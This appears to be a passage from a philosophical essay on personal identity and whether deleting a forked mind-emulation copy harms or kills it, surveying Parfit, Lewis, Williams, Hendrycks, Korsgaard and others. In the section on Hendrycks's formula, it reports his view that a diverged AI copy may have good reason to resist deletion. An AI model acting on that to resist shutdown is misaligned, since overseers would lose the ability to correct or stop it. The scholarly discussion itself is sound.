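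He defends this with what he calls the Branch-Line Case. A new scanner records a traveller's body without destroying it, but damages his heart. The traveller learns that he will die within days, while his replica on Mars can expect to live another forty years. They talk over a video link, and the replica promises to care for the traveller's wife and children and to finish his book. This consoles the traveller only a little. The replica is psychologically continuous with the traveller as he was when he pressed the button that morning, but not with the traveller as he is now.

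Parfit replies with the example of a sleeping pill that he had taken himself. People who take it stay awake for an hour but the next day remember nothing of the second half-hour. During that half-hour, they are on a short branch of their own. If they solve a problem that has been worrying them, they have to leave themselves a letter somewhere obvious. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor. Speaks observes that people are not terrified of taking such a pill. They might prefer to remember the half-hour, but they don't think of it as the last of their lives.

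The traveller's position is stranger in one respect, because he and his replica are alive at the same time, whereas the person who wakes up after taking the pill was not around during the lost half-hour. To deal with this overlap, Parfit imagines a student who can divide his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam, try a different method in each half, and then reunite the halves. Neither stream of consciousness includes awareness of the thoughts in the other, but Parfit thinks it plausible that only one person sat the exam.

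Neither comparison matches the one-hour copy exactly, because the pill involves no overlap and the student ends up remembering both calculations. To combine them, suppose a drug erases one of the student's streams just before they reunite, so that he keeps the page of working but forgets writing it. This is very close to what happens to the copy, which leaves its contract notes behind. If neither the pill nor the divided exam is frightening, it is hard to see why the combination should be. The main remaining difference is that the student has a single brain throughout, and Parfit's critics dispute his claim that this doesn't matter.

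Both comparisons also involve short periods. Parfit thinks an overlap of ten seconds or ten minutes makes little difference. But if the replica had already lived its own life for forty years, he would consider the traveller's prospect much worse than ordinary survival, though still better than ordinary death. He gives no figure in between. He also admits that this is one of the cases where his view is "hardest to believe". Before the scan, the traveller can look forward to the replica's life. Afterwards, he has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward along the other branch. Parfit thinks this difficulty is unsurprising and so isn't a good objection.

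It isn't clear whether siblings have relation R to each other. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that they do, and that this causes trouble for Parfit. At 9:59 the copy has nearly all the same beliefs, plans and memories as the worker, because both minds inherited them from the worker at 9:00. If shared inheritance is enough for relation R, it connects the two branches through their common origin. But then the copy also has relation R to the worker at 9:30, and we don't ordinarily think of someone as surviving in another person who exists at the same time. The paper presents three ways out, all of which create problems for Parfit. One is to admit that relation R doesn't capture what people ordinarily mean by survival. If relation R instead runs only forwards in time, the copy has it to nobody after 10:00, and Parfit's defence relies entirely on the comparisons with the pill and the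 exam.

Siblings also drift apart faster than a person drifts from her own past, because both are changing. Suppose that each year a mind loses, at random, 5 percent of its remaining memories and traits from before the fork. After ten years, the worker and the copy have each kept about 60 percent, but not the same 60 percent, so they have only about 36 percent in common. They are then as far apart as the worker will be from her 9:00 self after twenty years. After an hour, the difference is negligible.

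### Counting the people in a fork

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, agrees with Parfit about which psychological relation matters, but he wants to keep the common-sense belief that identity matters too, so he says that there were two people even before the fork. For Lewis, a person is a whole series of brief stages, and two people can share their early stages as two roads can share a stretch before they part. The copy and the worker shared every stage until 9:00. To make this sound less odd, we can count people by the stages they have at a given moment, as the course notes *Survival and Identity* describe. At 8:59 there is only one stage, so we can say that there is one person in the room.

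On Lewis's account, someone does die at 10:00, and this person's life began when the worker's did. Parfit objected that this person wanted to live on and didn't get what he wanted, because someone else survives. Lewis replied that the two people share every thought before the fork, so neither can have a wish about itself alone. They can wish only that at least one of them will survive, which Lewis calls the weak desire, or that both will, which he calls the strong desire. If they had the strong desire, the worker also failed to get what mattered to her, which seems wrong. So Lewis thinks they must have mainly the weak desire, which the worker's survival satisfies.

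He adds a test from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this insurance has mainly the weak desire to survive.

Lewis's reply explains why the worker might be content at 8:59, but it gives the copy less reason to be content at 9:59. By then the two no longer share their thoughts, so the copy can wish that it, in particular, will still be alive at lunchtime, and the deletion will frustrate that wish.

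Baber (2024) avoids the conclusion that two people were in the room before the fork. On her account, one person exists before the fork and two exist after it, each of whom was that person, and the question of how many there were all along has no answer. The worker becomes two people, so she loses nothing by forking. But this doesn't make the deletion any easier for the copy, because it has the worker's entire past and after 10:00 there will be nobody who was the copy at 9:59.

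Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, defends a view called branching identity and objects to calling only the uploaded person a copy. When a cell divides, neither new cell is the original, and he thinks the same may be true when a mind divides. He thinks it is circular to argue, as people often do, that if a scan left your body unharmed, you would stay where you were while a copy woke up in the computer. The word "you" in that argument already assigns your identity to the person in the old body. That person feels that the upload has failed, the person in the computer feels that it has worked, and we have no good reason to trust only the first.

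This puts the worker and the copy on an equal footing, so an employer couldn't excuse deleting the copy by saying that it was only a copy. Ending the worker at 10:00 and keeping the copy that had read the contract would have been just as great a loss. Wiley also holds that two bodies with exactly the same pattern share a single identity until their experiences differ, and have separate identities after that. The copy therefore has its own identity almost from the start. Branching identity makes it easier to see uploading as survival, but it gives no special reason to take deletion lightly.

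In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker gives a more reassuring account based on the distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, those are twenty tokens of one type. *Hamlet* is also a type, and it survives the loss of Shakespeare's manuscript if someone has made a faithful copy. Walker argues that a person can survive as a type in the same way, although he accepts that the original token is gone.

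Walker thinks this can be worth it. In one of his stories, you will have a severe stroke within twelve hours, and aliens offer to make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of you lives past tonight. He expects that some people who say the body is essential would hesitate to keep the damaged one. In another story, people discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body every night for as long as there have been humans. He thinks hardly anyone would decide that they had been born that morning and had no duty to look after their children. But the replacements in the second story remember the previous day in full, and the replica in the first lacks memories of a few hours at most.

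What Walker's account implies for siblings depends on how much two tokens can differ and still be of the same type. After an hour, the copy is like an edition of *Hamlet* with one extra line, but after ten years it may be a different play. Parfit has a more basic objection to thinking of oneself as a type. In one sense of the word, types are abstract, like numbers, so a person-type would still exist after the universe was destroyed. If that counted as survival, nobody would have any reason to keep even one copy running.

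### A loss that grows

Some writers think the loss comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines a conscious robot called Shriya who makes a backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from the last backup. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to dying in a video game and going back to a save point. He then considers longer gaps. If Shriya died at thirty-five and hadn't been able to afford a backup for ten years, the new Shriya would be twenty-five. If the last backup dated from when she was five, her ending would seem much more like death, since the child would probably grow up into someone very different.

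He shows that the puzzle extends beyond grief to promises and blame, though he doesn't offer a rule for such cases. The first Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, and the second dreads the idea. Perhaps the second should keep the promise if the backup is five months old, but not if it was made in childhood. If the first Shriya committed a crime in July, the second can say that a different person did it. She could point out that nobody would blame her for the other Shriya's actions in July if the March backup had been installed in a second body straight away. The actual case differs only in that the backup was installed later.

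Restoring a backup therefore amounts to a delayed fork. The new Shriya is a sibling of the one who died, just as the worker is a sibling of the one-hour copy. Anyone who thinks a backup makes a fatal accident fairly harmless should think much the same about deleting a copy whose sibling is still running. If losing ten years to an accident is a serious loss, so is deleting a branch that split off ten years ago.

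Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns the idea of degrees into a formula. He wrote it mainly for AI systems, but he argues that it applies to humans as well. An agent should value an outcome by taking each being's wellbeing, *w*, multiplying it by how connected that being is to the agent, *c*, and adding up the results:

S = Σ *c* × *w*

An egoist sets *c* at 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for every sentient creature. Hendrycks proposes a middle position. Connectedness is the share of the agent's distinctive information that a being carries, and when several beings carry the same piece, they divide the credit equally. If an AI system makes a thousand identical copies of itself for a task and then shuts down 999 of them, the remaining copy gets all the credit and the agent has lost nothing. Hendrycks says this is closer to closing browser tabs than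 to killing a thousand people. Copies that have different experiences begin to hold information that no other copy has, and a copy that has diverged too far may have good reason to resist deletion.

The formula also shows how fast the loss grows. Let *H* be the information the worker and the copy share, and *h* the information only the copy has. While both are running, they split the credit for *H*. When the employer deletes the copy, the worker gets all of that credit, and only *h* disappears. If the two are equally well off, the loss from the copy's point of view is *h* ÷ (*H* + *h*) of what it had. Suppose, unrealistically, that every year of life adds the same amount of information and nobody forgets anything. Then the first Shriya loses about 1 percent in the five-month case, 29 percent in the ten-year case, and 86 percent if the backup dates from when she was five. For a copy aged thirty-five,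 losing an hour is a loss of about one part in 300,000. In real life, though, a week in which someone loses a child may matter more than several quiet years.

Identical copies share the credit, so a thousand of them in pain count for no more in the agent's calculation than one would. On Bostrom and Shulman's way of counting experience, a thousand suffering copies would be far worse than one. Hendrycks acknowledges there may be better measures of connectedness than his.

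A graded view also has to account for the people who knew the copy, such as the husband of the copy that runs for ten years and marries. Parfit argues that love for someone should transfer to her replica but not to her identical twin, because only the replica remembers their life together. By that standard, a mind restored from the 9:00 file is more like the twin, because it doesn't remember the marriage. It might comfort the worker's old friends, but the copy's husband would still have lost his spouse.

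### Irreversible loss

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of personal identity. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) argues that even if living brains turn out to be unpredictable in a way that emulations are not, this would not make it acceptable to kill an emulation. He opposes all irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner", and he therefore thinks that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder. If other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one, and the deletion is at worst like damage to property.

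This would explain why people untroubled by the deletion of the one-hour copy may object once the worker and the backup are gone too. But an employer who kept the backup and a perfect log of the hour would not have permanently destroyed anything.

But Aaronson's comparison with property damage is strictly true only of exact duplicates. Once a copy starts to have its own experiences, it is the last copy of whatever those experiences have added. How serious it is to end that copy must depend on how much it has that nobody else does, so his position also becomes stricter as copies diverge.

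Aaronson's view differs from Parfit's on who suffers the loss. Aaronson says that deleting the last copy is wrong because it deprives the rest of society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience. He chooses this reason because nobody can check whether another being has an inner life. But it gives weak protection to a mind that nobody else has a use for. The exception for owners also needs explaining, because the copy, the worker and the employer could each claim to own the copy's hour.

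### How much these arguments excuse

Most of these arguments imply that ending a copy is a small matter only if it branched off recently and a close sibling survives, but none sets a time limit. Parfit accepts ten minutes, and forty years is far too long, but an employer would still have to judge cases in between, such as a copy whose one-day job has turned into a month.

Even if a copy loses little by ending, the hour before still matters. Someone who knew she would be in agony during the half-hour that the sleeping pill erases would have good reason to dread it, because she would forget it only afterwards. The same goes for a copy that spends its hour exhausted or afraid.

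Large numbers of copies raise a further difficulty. A company that ends a thousand one-hour copies a day erases about six weeks of experience daily and more than forty years of it annually, though no single branch loses more than an hour. We could compare each copy with its surviving sibling and count a thousand small losses a day, or we could add up all the experience that nobody will remember. Relation R is a measure of how much one mind has in common with another, and it doesn't determine which way of counting is right.

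## The case that ending a copy kills someone

People who think the deletion at 10:00 is a killing can reach that view in two ways. Some deny that a copy continues the life of the person it came from. If they are right, the worker's survival does nothing for the copy, because the copy was never her. Others accept most of what Parfit says about survival but still think the copy loses its life, because at 9:59 it is a conscious subject with plans and years ahead of it. Proof that uploading preserves the person would refute only the first group, since the second group objects that this particular copy had a future. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) notes that even advocates of emulation disagree here. Some think each branch becomes a distinct person at once and that ending it is a death, while others think deletion may be permissible in some contexts if the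 memories persist.

### Two men who remember being Guy Fawkes

In an argument first published in 1956 and reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man called Charles who wakes up with a new character and claims to remember things he never did. All the claims that historians can check fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Williams then supposes that the same thing happens to Charles's brother Robert. They can't both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once and the brothers would be the same man. Nothing favours one brother over the other, so it is best to say that both have become very like Fawkes. But Charles has the same relation to Fawkes whether or not anything happens to Robert, so even if Charles were the only one, we should say just that he has become very like Fawkes.

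Williams admits that he can't disprove the objection that one claimant can be Fawkes although two can't. But he replies that calling the single claimant "identical" with Fawkes would add nothing to saying that their characters and memories are exactly similar. We can distinguish living in the same house from living in exactly similar houses, because we can follow a house through space and time. We can't draw that distinction for characters or memories, since two men with the same character just have exactly similar characters. Only a body can be followed in this way, so Williams concludes that personal identity without a body is an empty idea.

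Parfit and Williams both consider a case with two equally good claimants to being the same person. Parfit infers that identity isn't what matters, whereas Williams infers that even a single claimant was never the same person. With emulations, a second claimant is realistic, since starting a file twice is as easy as starting it once. On Williams's view, the mind that the employer starts from the 9:00 file is somebody new who resembles the worker, and so is any mind restarted from a backup after an accident. So at 9:59 the copy can't console itself that it will live on as the worker.

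It is hard to say what an emulation's body is. Operators of large computing centres routinely move running programs between machines, for instance when a server needs maintenance. If the body is the chips, every move kills one mind and starts another. If the body is the running program, on whatever machine, then it is a pattern, and a pattern can continue in two places. Living tissue can also divide, as in Parfit's case of the triplets, so duplication is a problem for bodily continuity too. A defender of bodily continuity can reply that anyone who tracks a body will see it divide, whereas someone who tracks Charles might never hear about Robert. But an operator who logs every fork can track an emulation just as closely.

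### Fear of tomorrow's pain

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, tells one story in two ways. In the first version, two men, A and B, enter a machine that copies the information in each man's brain into the other's. The experimenter will then give $100,000 to one of the two bodies and torture the other, and each man chooses beforehand, on selfish grounds, which body should get which. Suppose A asks for B's body to get the money, and the experimenter tortures it instead. The person in B's body will remember making A's choice and complain that he didn't get what he chose. The men seem to have swapped bodies, and it seems that each should care about what happens to the body that ends up with his memories.

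In the second version, a man who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds, one step at a time, that you will have forgotten the warning by then, that you will have forgotten everything, that you will have false memories, and that he will copy those memories from another living person. Williams doesn't think any of this would make you less afraid. Yet the same things happen to A in the first version.

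To find the point at which A's fear should stop, Williams divides the change into six cases:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He acquires invented memories.
4. The new memories and character fit B's life.
5. They come from B's brain, and B stays as he was.
6. B also receives A's.

The sixth case adds nothing to what happens to A. If he was right to fear the pain in the fifth, it is hard to see how an operation on someone else could make his fear pointless. Calling the case borderline doesn't help, because A can't picture a pain that is neither his nor someone else's. Williams ends up unsure which choice would be wise. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, discusses Williams's observation that imagining the case from the inside supports bodily continuity, while imagining it from the outside supports psychological continuity.

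Suppose the employer tells the copy at 9:30 that either it or the worker will feel a sharp pain at 9:50. The copy would surely fear its own pain and, at most, feel sorry about hers, even though their minds are still almost identical. This is good evidence that there are two subjects after the fork. It is weaker evidence that deleting the copy kills someone, because nobody feels anything at 10:01, and Parfit could agree about who feels the pain at 9:50.

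### Animals, paintings and novels

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal lives. Its best-known defender, Eric Olson, points out that an animal is sitting in your chair and seems to be thinking your thoughts. If you were something other than the animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you could never tell which one you were.

Many people find it more natural to think they would go wherever their brain went. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber imagines surgeons removing every part of someone's body except the working brain, and finds it hard to deny that the person would still exist in a very reduced form. Some animalists try to allow for this by saying the animal could survive as a brain. On the standard version of animalism, though, the brain isn't essential to the organism's survival.

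Animalism implies that a human being who uploads destructively dies, because the animal dies. It implies much less about the worker, who is already an emulation. If she is conscious, she is some other kind of thing, and animalists would have to explain what it takes for that kind of thing to continue existing. They can still say that she is not the human being whose brain engineers scanned, and that this human being doesn't live on in any member of her lineage.

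Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues more generally that a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object. As a child, he wondered how a sheet of paper could travel down a telephone line and still be in the fax machine afterwards. The machine had sent only instructions, which another machine used to print a second sheet. A novel, like *Hamlet* in Walker's example, can outlast its manuscript, but a painter who loses a canvas won't be satisfied with photographs of it. If people are like novels, a scan could preserve someone, but she could then have as many instances as a book has copies, none more genuine than the others.

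Goldwater says that most theories of identity, including those that define a person by her memories, treat people like paintings. Memory theories may seem compatible with uploading because they describe memories moving between bodies, but their thought experiments usually move the brain or soul that holds the memories instead of copying the memories. He takes no position on whether minds are abstract, though he thinks the idea deserves more respect than it gets. People love symphonies, which composers can even revise, although critics have said that nobody could love an abstract object.

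Goldwater's argument could therefore support either description of the 10:00 deletion. The employer destroys a second painting if minds are like paintings, however closely it resembles the first, but only one copy of a book with a few notes in the margin if minds are like novels. Goldwater also discusses only identity, setting aside Parfit's claim that something else matters. We value an original canvas partly because the painter touched it, and Parfit would ask why anyone should value her own brain for a reason like that.

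### Whether the speed of replacement matters

The pessimist takes the case of BioDave and DigiDave to show that destructive uploading kills Dave, since destroying his body can't turn a copy into him. An optimist who doesn't want Dave's survival to depend on what happens to another body could say that DigiDave is Dave whether or not the original body survives. But this seems to make DigiDave and BioDave the same person, even though they may think different thoughts. Chalmers thinks the optimist does best to treat the scan as a fork and agree with Parfit that Dave's relation to each of them contains what matters in survival. But then it is no longer obvious why BioDave should keep Dave's house.

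Chalmers also argues for the other side. Suppose engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do the same work, and he remains conscious throughout. Each month's Dave seems to be the same person as the previous month's, so after 100 months the wholly artificial Dave is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say which replacement killed him, and if the replacements are made small enough, they have to name a single neuron. But neurons die in healthy people too, so losing one could also kill a healthy person. An opponent could say instead that Dave dies gradually, but then ordinary changes in the brain might be gradually killing all of us. Suppose the process is then sped up to take hours, then seconds, and finally no time at all. If Dave survives the slow versions, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive the instant one. This contradicts the pessimist's conclusion,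 so at least one of the two arguments must be unsound.

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must either both preserve the person or both fail to. They first compare replacing a whole brain at once with scanning it and building an identical artificial brain elsewhere. The resulting brains differ only in location, and even an artificial neuron that replaces a real one in place sits a few microns from where the old one was. It would be absurd to say that a person survives a move of 93 centimetres but not 94. They then compare instant with slow replacement. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing the brain would take about 1,000 days, and there seems to be no particular faster speed at which the procedure would start to kill the person.

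Goldwater would reject the comparison, because he doesn't count gradual replacement as uploading. Replacing the fibres of a letter one by one isn't the same as faxing it. Weber, replying directly to Wiley and Koene, thinks that speed does matter, for reasons unconnected with minds. A tree can replace its parts over the years and remain the same tree, but if all its cells vanished at once and new ones appeared in their place, it would be a new tree. He thinks the difference lies in immanent causation, the way an object's earlier states bring about its later ones. A new part has to work with the old parts for a while before it belongs to the object.

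Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If someone replaces one part per unit, then at any moment 97 of the parts that cause the object's next state are old. At five parts per unit, 85 are old, and at ten, 70 are. If someone replaces all the parts at once, none are old. Starting a mind from a file is like replacing all the parts at once, so on Weber's view the copy is not the worker.

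In this model, the proportion of parts that are new at any moment is roughly the time a part takes to settle in divided by the time the whole replacement takes. If an artificial neuron needed one second to settle in, engineers could replace a brain in an hour, and 99.97 percent of the parts would be old at any moment. Weber gives a good reason to distinguish instant replacement from slow replacement, but his model may allow very quick procedures, and nobody knows how long settling in would take. He accepts that there may be borderline cases of survival. He thinks they seem impossible because we imagine them from the inside, where an experience is either ours or not, but he thinks this limit on our imagination doesn't show that they can't happen.

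Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, thinks that even replacing a brain gradually wouldn't preserve the person. A brain's computation depends on its particular tissue. The brain constantly uses energy, has adapted to its own physical quirks, and wears out. If consciousness is computation of this kind, an emulation without these features is unconscious, and any consciousness in one that has them belongs to "it" and never to "me". Critics object that the normal turnover of cells would then kill us too. Wang replies that a living brain maintains itself from within, while engineers would be replacing its workings from outside. His evidence is thin, because the brain's lower energy use under deep anaesthesia shows only that consciousness and metabolism go together in brains. Even if he is right, his view doesn't help those who condemn ordinary deletion,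 because either the copy isn't conscious at 9:59 or it is a kind of mind that no one could have started from a file.

### What the copy would have had

If the copy is a separate person, we still need to know how much it loses when it is ended at 10:00, since it won't be around to miss anything. Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) gives the deprivation account, on which death is bad for someone because it deprives her of the good life she would otherwise have had. A follower of Parfit can accept this, because even if the worker would have survived in either branch, ending one branch takes away the future it would have had.

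Suppose the worker is copied at thirty-five and the copy would otherwise have enjoyed life until seventy-five. The copy loses forty good years if the employer ends it after an hour, but only thirty if the employer waits ten years. Ending it sooner therefore takes more from it, whereas on the graded views of Schwitzgebel and Hendrycks, a copy ended after an hour loses almost nothing.

Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), thinks the deprivation account leaves something out, because it makes a newborn's death worse than a twenty-year-old's. He gives less weight to a future good if the individual who dies has only weak psychological links to the later self who would have enjoyed it. He calls an interest weighted this way a time-relative interest. A newborn has a long future to lose but hardly any psychological links to the person who would live it, so its time-relative interest in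 living on is weak.

The one-hour copy has the memories, character and plans of a thirty-five-year-old, and it is as closely linked to its own next week as the worker is to hers. Suppose a good year counts for 1 and links to later years weaken by 5 percent annually. Then the one-hour copy's remaining forty years count for about 17, and the ten-year copy's remaining thirty count for about 16.

| Measure of the loss | Ended after an hour | Ended after ten years |
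|---|---|---|
| Share of the copy's information that no other mind holds | About 1 part in 300,000 | 22 percent |
| Good years it would have had | 40 | 30 |
| The same years, weighted by its links to them | About 17 | About 16 |

The input figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If we measure what disappears from the world, the loss starts near zero and grows, but if we measure the future the copy would have had, it is very large from the first hour.

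An employer can't dismiss the copy's loss of forty years by saying that nobody was ever going to run it after 10:00, because the employer decided that. A kidnapper can't excuse killing a prisoner today by saying that he had planned to starve her tomorrow. We should compare ending the copy with what the employer could reasonably have done instead. If slow retirement costs a few cents a year, the copy has lost a real alternative. If computers are so scarce that keeping this copy means ending another, it still loses its future, but the employer may have had no better choice.

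Parfit could point out that the copy also has something close to his relation R with the worker, who still has forty years to live. However, the worker will have those years whether or not the employer deletes the copy, so deletion leaves one good future where there would have been two. To conclude that the copy loses nothing, we have to assume that a second future is worth very little to someone who already has one. Lewis's weak desire and Hendrycks's method of sharing credit both imply this. But Parfit himself compared division to a drug that doubles the years of life. Someone who expected eighty more years and learns she will have forty isn't about to die, but she has lost a great deal.

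McMahan has a different reason for not counting the worker's years. He ties both identity and reasonable self-concern to the continued working of the same brain. That excludes the worker, but also leaves it unclear how his view applies to minds without a brain.

### Forgetting and ending

Hanson compared the end of a copy to a drunken party, and Parfit compared it to the half-hour erased by a sleeping pill. But the people in both comparisons wake up and go on with their lives, and the copy does not.

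Williams's second story suggests a way to test the comparison. People can fear future pain even when they expect amnesia first, so a woman who takes the pill tonight can still dread tomorrow's visit to the dentist. Suppose the worker has a dentist's appointment at 10:30, and someone mentions this to the copy at 9:55. If the copy is only about to forget an hour, it should dread the drill as it would dread any appointment of its own. But few people who imagine being the copy would expect to feel the drill.

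A Parfitian will reply that the test assumes what is in dispute. In both cases, a later mind has almost everything that was in an earlier one. The mind that exists at 10:30 lacks only the copy's last hour, and the mind that exists the morning after the pill lacks only the woman's last half-hour. A critic who calls the second mind the woman's own, but the first somebody else's, must explain the difference. If the difference is a fact beyond brains, bodies and connected mental events, it is the further fact that Parfit denies.

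Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, believes in something like it. He cares whether any future experiences will have the quality of being his, which he calls "mineness", and not whether the person called Sebastian Gäb continues to exist. If someone connected your brain to his so that you both saw the same flower in the same way, there would still be two experiences, one his and one yours. But he says he doesn't know what makes an experience his, or even how his self lasts from one day to the next, so he can't show that the woman who takes the pill gets her morning while the copy doesn't. He would advise a dying person to upload because they have nothing to lose, but that reason doesn't apply to a healthy copy at 9:59, which has a lot to lose.

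The critic can make the argument without appealing to mineness. As the anonymous reader of Hanson's blog pointed out, a forgotten night still affects the brain that wakes up, whereas nothing in the copy's hour affects the worker. This is an unmysterious difference in what Weber calls immanent causation.

We can test how much the causal difference matters by removing most of it. We can imagine a pill that returns every cell to its exact state half an hour earlier. An operator could do the same to an emulation by loading the 9:00 file into the copy's own machine at 10:00 and letting it run. Nothing from the hour would be left, but the same hardware would carry on. Someone who could accept this reset but not deleting the copy must think that the hardware matters in itself. Someone who dreads both should also dread this pill, and can't take comfort from ordinary forgetting.

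Comparing the end of a copy to forgetting a party therefore supports less than Hanson and Parfit want. People are calm about forgetting a party because they are sure they will wake up afterwards, and they usually keep something of the night. Those who already believe that a sibling is nearly as good as a successor can extend that calm to the end of a copy, but the comparison gives others little reason to adopt that belief.

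### Ordinary concern and the need to act

The philosopher Mark Johnston agrees with Parfit that there are no souls but doesn't think this should change how we care about ourselves. In *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997), he says that people care directly about themselves, their families and their friends. They never based this concern on a theory of souls, so they needn't give it up when they learn that the theory is false.

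Johnston also objects to Parfit's argument that if being the same person just consists in certain other facts, only those other facts can matter. If physicalism is true, Johnston says, everything consists in the movements of particles, and no movement of a particle matters in itself, so by Parfit's reasoning nothing would matter. Parfit replied that he meant only cases where the higher-level fact is a matter of how we describe the lower-level ones. Whether someone is in pain is more than a matter of description. This leaves them disagreeing about whether personal identity is more like pain or more like the question of which new party is the old French Socialist Party.

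Johnston allows that if someone divided, it would be reasonable for her to extend her self-concern to both successors. He regards division as an odd exception that shouldn't change how we care in normal cases. That may be good advice for human beings, but an emulation that forks every morning before breakfast can hardly treat forking as an exception. Still, at 9:59 the copy cares about its own next hour in just the ordinary way that Johnston defends. (He later came to think that a person's own dispositions help determine what she survives.)

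Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, also accepts Parfit's metaphysics for the sake of argument. Even if no deep fact makes her the same as the person who will have her body next year, Korsgaard thinks she has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent. She argues that at any moment you may want several things, but you have one body and can only do one thing with it, so you have to decide as one agent. You also have to act as one agent over time, because almost everything worth doing takes a while. *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019) emphasises that an agent has to presuppose this unity in order to act, rather than discovering it by finding a single self inside her.

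On this view, the copy becomes a separate agent almost as soon as it is forked. At 9:20 it has to decide whether to reread clause six, and the worker can't decide for it. If it also hopes to learn the cello, which doesn't interest her, deleting it ends a plan that nobody else will carry out. But several bodies can share one plan. If the copy wants only a properly checked contract, it has finished by 10:00, and if it wants the worker's career to go well, she will keep working toward that herself. Members of one of Shulman's superorganisms might count as a single agent. Korsgaard's argument therefore makes a much stronger case against deleting a copy with private ambitions than against deleting a contented spur.

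The Pomona College course notes *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999) raise the worry that Korsgaard's practical conclusions presuppose theoretical ones. Before the copy can plan for its future, it has to know which later mind will act on its intentions, and it can't learn this from its need to plan. A Parfitian could add that we may have to think of ourselves as lasting agents to get anything done, and still be wrong to dread the end of a branch.

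### What remains acceptable

Almost all of these views allow copying, provided that nobody ends the copies. Someone who thinks a copy is a new person can welcome it as one, and the deprivation account gives no reason to object to a new life that goes well. An animalist could agree to a nondestructive scan but would expect to stay in her own body and die in it. Chalmers and Weber both prefer gradual replacement to a scan that destroys the brain, and Chalmers says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were staying in an increasingly slow biological body.

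On the deprivation account, a pause doesn't harm the copy if someone restarts it later and its remaining years are as good as they would have been. People who think hardware matters will also ask which machine it restarts on. Chalmers compares reviving a frozen brain to waking someone from a long coma. Williams emphasizes the body, but he imagines doctors storing the information from a man's brain in a device while they repair or even renew the brain, and then putting it back. He thinks it would be an exaggeration to insist that the man couldn't then have his old memories. Weber, by contrast, says that if one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled away, we couldn't bring it back even by reassembling the original matter. Someone who agrees with him might accept a pause only if the employer keeps the copy's machine as well as its file.

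A copy could also pass something on when it stops. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes a "delegate", a copy limited to one task and a fixed lifespan, which finishes by writing a report called a testament. In Greg Bear's *Eon* novels, partial copies merge back into the person they came from. Less is lost when a copy passes on more, but its receiver then has more to reconcile with her own memories. The one-hour copy already leaves its contract notes, and a longer report wouldn't give it any more of a future. A full merge would give it a successor who remembers its hour, which should satisfy most people who accept Parfit's view of survival but object to the deletion. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the copy lives only as long as its own machine runs, because that machine would still stop at 10:00.

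## The view that attitudes help decide who survives

Some philosophers think that whether someone survives an event depends in part on how she, or the people around her, are disposed to anticipate, plan, blame and reward. Parfit and most of his critics assume instead that facts about brains, memories or causes determine who survives, and they ask which attitudes fit those facts. If survival does depend partly on attitudes, people in a society that came to accept forking might not only stop worrying about it but also survive things that would kill people like us.

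### Persons and nations

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, compare persons to nations. A nation consists of land, people and practices, such as obeying one government. When those practices collapsed in East Germany in 1989, the nation soon ceased to exist, although its land and people remained. Similarly, they think a person consists of a conscious being together with certain practices, such as looking forward to some future experiences as its own, planning for them, and taking the blame for some past actions. They call these practices conventions, but they don't mean arbitrary ones like driving on the left, and evolution may have wired some of these practices into the brain.

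Most of these conventions are so settled that nobody notices them. Everyone has a special concern for the future being who will have both their body and their memories. Puzzles arise when the body and the memories are separated, because people have never had to adopt a convention for that case. Human beings rarely face such cases except in thought experiments, but an emulation might face them daily.

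Miller develops the idea in *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism*. She imagines two communities that know the same facts about a teletransportation machine. The "somatophiles" care only about a future in which they keep their present bodies, while the "teletransporters" care about whoever will inherit their memories. Miller thinks each community is right about itself, so a somatophile who enters the machine dies and a teletransporter who enters it survives.

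Two lineages of emulations could differ in a similar way. In one, a copy about to be deleted looks forward to the original worker's afternoon as its own. In the other, copies look forward only to experiences that will come with memories of the present moment. If attitudes settle the matter, only copies in the first lineage survive the deletion at 10:00, although the computers do exactly the same things in both.

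A law or company policy couldn't bring this about by itself. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller consider a government that declares brown-haired people not to be persons. Those people would still be persons unless they eventually stopped caring about their own futures. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think social practices matter to identity only through their effects on individuals. So an employer can't make it true that every copy lives on in its original just by writing it in the staff handbook.

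People may not know what their own practices imply. Before anyone has used a teletransporter, nobody knows how travellers will feel afterwards about what they did before the trip, or whether their neighbours will still hold them responsible for it. Miller suspects that people have the relevant dispositions all along, and that using the machine reveals them. Likewise, the first emulations to fork might have to do so to find out whether they survive forking.

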